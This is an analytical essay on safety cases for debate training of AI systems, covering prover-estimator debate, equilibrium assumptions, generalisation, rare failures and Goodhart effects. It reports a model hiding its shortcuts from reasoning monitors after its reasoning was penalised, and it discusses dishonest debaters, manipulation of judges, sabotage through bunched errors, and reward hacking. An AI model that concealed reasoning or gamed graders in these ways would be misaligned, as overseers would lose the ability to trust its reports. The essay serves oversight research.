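Developers who cannot follow an AI system's work cannot reliably reward it for being right. In debate training, proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer, a human judge (or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge does not need to understand the whole answer. Suppose one model has written a large program and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and the argument narrows to which version of a software library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

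A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, but a debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. The opponent can quickly test whether x is prime and learn that it is not, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the opponent cannot say which range to dispute. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

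Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor while still being certain that one of them does. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, so the prover earns little by obfuscating.

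### Four claims, and what each needs from training

Buhl and colleagues' safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. Close to such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
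4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 1 and 2 depend on reaching an equilibrium, and claims 3 and 4 depend on errors staying rare.

Claim 1 requires much more than a typical convergence theorem provides. Those theorems concern a single loss and usually guarantee only a small gradient. In a game, each player's loss changes as the other player learns, and gradient steps can fail to converge even when the losses are smooth. Suppose one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. If both take simultaneous gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, their squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) grows by 1 per cent per step. After 1,000 steps, they are about 145 times as far from it as they were at the start. Other methods do converge on this game, but the example shows that a convergence theorem for a single loss does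 not carry over to games.

Buhl and colleagues would support claim 1 partly by observing that further training brings diminishing returns, which is evidence of a local equilibrium. To argue that the equilibrium is global, they cite a result that algorithms can efficiently solve certain games whose strategies can all be listed in a table. They call this weak evidence, since a neural network's strategies cannot be listed this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field. It argues that research on debate should put learning at its centre, because a protocol that can certify answers does not by itself teach a model to compute them.

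### How close to equilibrium is close enough

Prover-estimator debate comes with a proof of Claim 2, but the proof requires a condition called stability. The estimator can give low probabilities even to true subclaims, so an honest prover needs arguments that hold despite small doubts about their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρp. Suppose two-thirds of a large number of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Then ρ = 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each study creates at most a 4 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ = 10.

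Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. An honest estimator can win, on average, against a prover with a false argument, whether or not the argument is stable, but an honest prover also loses if all its arguments are unstable.

The theorem also says how accurate the equilibrium must be. Let d be the number of times the debate narrows, and let α be the most that either debater falls short of its best payoff. The prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if

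α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

The same small number also limits the share of questions for which the prover cannot answer its own subclaims and the share for which it has no stable argument.

With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent correct answers, and the limit is 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. Since the reward in the last round can be as large as 1, developers would have to train the debaters to within about two millionths of their best payoff, and stable arguments could be missing for only about one question in 410,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. But if payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the average that precisely takes about 1.7 billion debates, compared with about 13,000 at ρ = 1.5. The guarantee may therefore be achievable for very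 stable arguments but not for ordinary ones, although a looser equilibrium could still be good enough in practice.

The proof itself contains a convergence theorem. To show that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build its probabilities by running gradient descent on a sequence of convex losses. The theorem's assumptions hold because the theorists chose the losses. However, the proof does not show that training a network would find such an estimator. The bound on the estimator's computation is also large. With ten subclaims per round, questions of 1,000 bits and the other numbers as above, it allows about 5 × 10²⁵ calls to the prover's model, ignoring constants. Like the widths in the theorems about wide networks, this number is sufficient but perhaps far larger than necessary.

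An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities of the subclaims. Three of the current authors found the error and corrected the definition. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the protocol appeared and cited it as forthcoming, so their claim 2 relied for a time on a proof that did not yet exist in a correct form, though nobody had deployed a system based on it.

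*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also notes that the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over questions, and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier debate theorems used. The paper presents a new protocol with worst-case guarantees for the stronger kind of equilibrium. This improves claim 2 but doesn't change claim 1, because training still has to find the equilibrium.

### Conditions to enforce, to refute or to take on trust

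The table sorts the conditions of the safety case by what a developer could do about them.

| Condition | Can developers enforce it? | Could a measurement refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training brings little improvement | Partly, by training for longer | Yes |
| No other policy would do much better | No | Yes, if a newly trained opponent starts winning |
| Training has tried the most rewarding strategies | Not with any known method | Sometimes, if another method finds a better one |
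| Small doubts do not overturn honest arguments | No, but the protocol rejects unstable ones | Yes, one argument at a time |
| Judges have no large systematic bias | No | Yes, on questions with known answers |
| A complete debate would reach the truth | No | No, on questions that people cannot check |
| Retraining continues during deployment | Yes | Yes |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Largely, through isolation and resets | Yes, if testers find a way |

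A complete debate would explore every possible argument and counterargument. It would be far too large to run, so real debates are supposed to approximate its result. Developers can check the result of a debate on a mathematical question against the right answer, but they have no answer to check against when the question is which research direction is promising. They need debate most for questions of this second kind.

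Convergence arguments typically assume that the training procedure alone determines which strategies a model tries. A model that can influence its own exploration would break this assumption. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out reliably and call it a major gap. They also leave the evidence for stability blank.

Most entries in the right-hand column are "yes", which is an improvement on theorems that assume only that some finite L exists. But failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists, just as a privacy audit that finds no violation does not confirm the claimed ε.

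### From low training loss to new inputs

Even if training converges to a very low loss, this alone does not guarantee that a network will work well on new data. The random-label experiments of 2016 showed this with an image network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. After memorising the true labels, the network classified more than 85 per cent of new pictures correctly. After memorising random labels, it did no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time. A theorem that covers only the training loss therefore cannot be used to distinguish between the two networks.

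Some later guarantees, such as Ji and Telgarsky's, extend to new inputs, but only under assumptions about the data. Memorisation is also less of a concern for large language models, because they train on most of their pretraining text only once. The loss on each batch, measured before the update, therefore measures how well they predict unfamiliar text.

These results concern new inputs from the same source as the training data, but deployment often brings inputs from a different source. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs. Because insects in such photographs usually sit on leaves, the model learned to associate leaves with insects, and it could fail when an insect appeared against another background. More photographs of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the rules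 "insect" and "leaves" fit them equally well.

Buhl and colleagues don't try to prove that honesty carries over to new inputs. Their system keeps debating and retraining during deployment, so unfamiliar inputs soon become training data. Let h be the most damage that one decision can do, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of decisions. They give the total loss compared with an aligned system as at most of order

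hk√T + hεT

where ε is the error rate that remains after training. With h = 1, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. From then on, the second term dominates, and it grows as fast as the number of decisions.

The √T bound in this formula is the kind that Kingma and Ba claimed for Adam. Such bounds usually come from online convex optimisation, and those proofs do not cover a large neural network trained by gradient steps. Developers can make sure the retraining happens, but they cannot guarantee that it will succeed. Claim 3 therefore also depends on a convergence assumption that seemed to be needed only for claim 1.

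### From a low error rate to no disasters

A low average error rate does not rule out severe failures. A system that makes an error once in every 10,000 uses should make about 100 errors in a million uses. If each error has an independent 1 per cent chance of being severe, the probability of at least one severe failure is about 63 per cent. With the same error rate, there could be dozens of severe failures if the errors fall mainly on the most dangerous requests.

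Training does little to remove rare, severe failures, because it weights them by frequency. A mistake that adds 10 to the loss on one input in a million raises the average loss by only 0.00001. Testing for these failures is also slow, because testers need about three million representative trials without one to be 95 per cent sure that they occur less than once in a million uses.

Buhl and colleagues handle this by restricting the setting. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one 12-hour run. They consider it straightforward to show from the error rate that the agent is unlikely to reach Z, but it is straightforward only if errors are roughly independent.

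Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent and sabotage requires Z = 30 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. But a system that takes 30 bad actions in every third run, and none in the others, also has an error rate of 1 per cent. The average alone shows only that the chance of sabotage is at most one in three. A system that looks for opportunities to sabotage would bunch its errors this way, and so would an honest system with a blind spot for one kind of experiment.

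Developers would therefore need a bound on errors *per run*, which a debate theorem about the average question does not give. Isolation and resets help with a different problem, errors adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the case does not extend to high-stakes settings, where a single bad action may be enough to cause serious harm.

### From the trained objective to the intended one

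The discussion so far assumes that the training objective is right. If it is wrong, better convergence can make the result worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, which earn a good grade without doing the task. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

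Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning contained related terms, fell by 61 per cent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes two more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

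If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while the number it acknowledged fell by only a tenth. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the comparison run makes it likely that the penalty was the cause. The result is also a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's strict sense, because optimisation itself broke the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

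Debate training optimises for the judge's verdict, which is also a proxy. A debater can win by being right or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and the equilibrium in claim 1 rewards whichever works better, so Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Does it follow that optimisation must stop?

Maier and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same problems. They start with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model actually achieves the best possible value of its objective on real-world data. They say it fails because the model's excess loss is the sum of three errors:

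- approximation error, because no network of the chosen design may be able to represent the best solution
- estimation error, because the training data are only a sample
- optimisation error, because training stops short of the best fit to that sample

They state that a single non-zero error is enough to refute the assumption because none of these errors can be negative, but the optimisation error can be. Suppose the best possible loss on real-world data is 0.25, the best network of this design achieves 0.30, and the network that fits the training sample best has overfitted and achieves 0.40. If training stops early at a network with a loss of 0.35, the optimisation error is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05. Errors can therefore partly cancel. Their total cannot be negative and is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so the conclusion that trained models do not fully satisfy their objectives still holds.

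But very little depends on that, because the assumption is so strong that even one avoidable mistake in a trillion uses violates it. Claim 2 of the debate case requires only a low error rate. Maier and colleagues do establish that, without some estimate of how far training fell short, having trained a model to be honest is not evidence that it is honest.

Maier and colleagues next use recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, in which the proxy equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. Selecting models with ever higher proxy scores remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, but can become useless or harmful if they are more common in the discrepancy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

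Maier and colleagues fear that harder selection can remove all the benefit of selecting. For example, suppose half of all candidate models are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. One in 100 of each kind also exploits a flaw in the scoring that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. Among models that score at least 1, about 99 per cent are good. Among those that score above 200, only about half are good, the same share as with no selection.

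However, it has not produced anything worse than a random choice, and it never can when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A better model can pass any given threshold with a smaller discrepancy, so the models that pass are, on average, at least as good as the models overall. The outcome can be worse than a random choice only if large discrepancies occur mainly in bad models. For example, if only bad models exploited the flaw, every model scoring above 200 would be bad. This may well happen, since cheating often replaces honest work, but it depends on the particular system and needs evidence.

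Maier and colleagues instead argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how the discrepancy behaves in extreme cases. They conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default and that a limit on optimisation is necessary. Not knowing which case applies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely. People may also still be able to notice the breaking point as optimisation approaches it, even if they can't locate it in advance. Google, for example, noticed that written reasoning and behaviour had diverged because it measured both.

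Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity to leave a safety margin. But nobody can say how large the margin should be without knowing where the danger begins, so a limit could easily be too high to help. Choosing a limit requires the kind of evidence about trained models that they treat as unavailable. The last step of their argument, from harmful over-optimisation to loss of control, also depends on the contested idea that capable agents tend to seek resources and resist correction whatever their goals.

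### Partial guarantees and testing

A developer can make a safety case even if no model fully satisfies its training objective. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the argument from training with others, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings, so that the case can be decent even if each argument has flaws. If three arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least one in 20. In the debate case, the judge is a common point of failure because the same judgements are used in training, retraining and the final check of each research paper.

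Tests of debate have produced some support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that models trained by debate exploit the grader less than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model grades another. The paper leaves "fuzzy" tasks without automatic grading and debaters who manipulate the judge to future work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed. The finding in its title complicates the safety case, because Buhl and colleagues plan to replace most human judges with models that imitate them, and debate may not help such models as it helps people.

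Both results check a prediction where checking is possible, as the learning-rate experiments did for convex theory, but neither proves or refutes an equilibrium. A safety case could use the theorem to choose a protocol and list what might go wrong, then base its claim on measured error rates. It would need new measurements whenever the model, the judge or the tasks changed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases on similar grounds. In industries where failures kill people, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system and keep revising it throughout the system's life to deal with particular hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify the system at the point of deployment. For the research agent, the older practice would mean starting with the ways a false paper could do harm and deciding before training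 which experiments somebody will repeat by hand, a check that works even if training did not converge.
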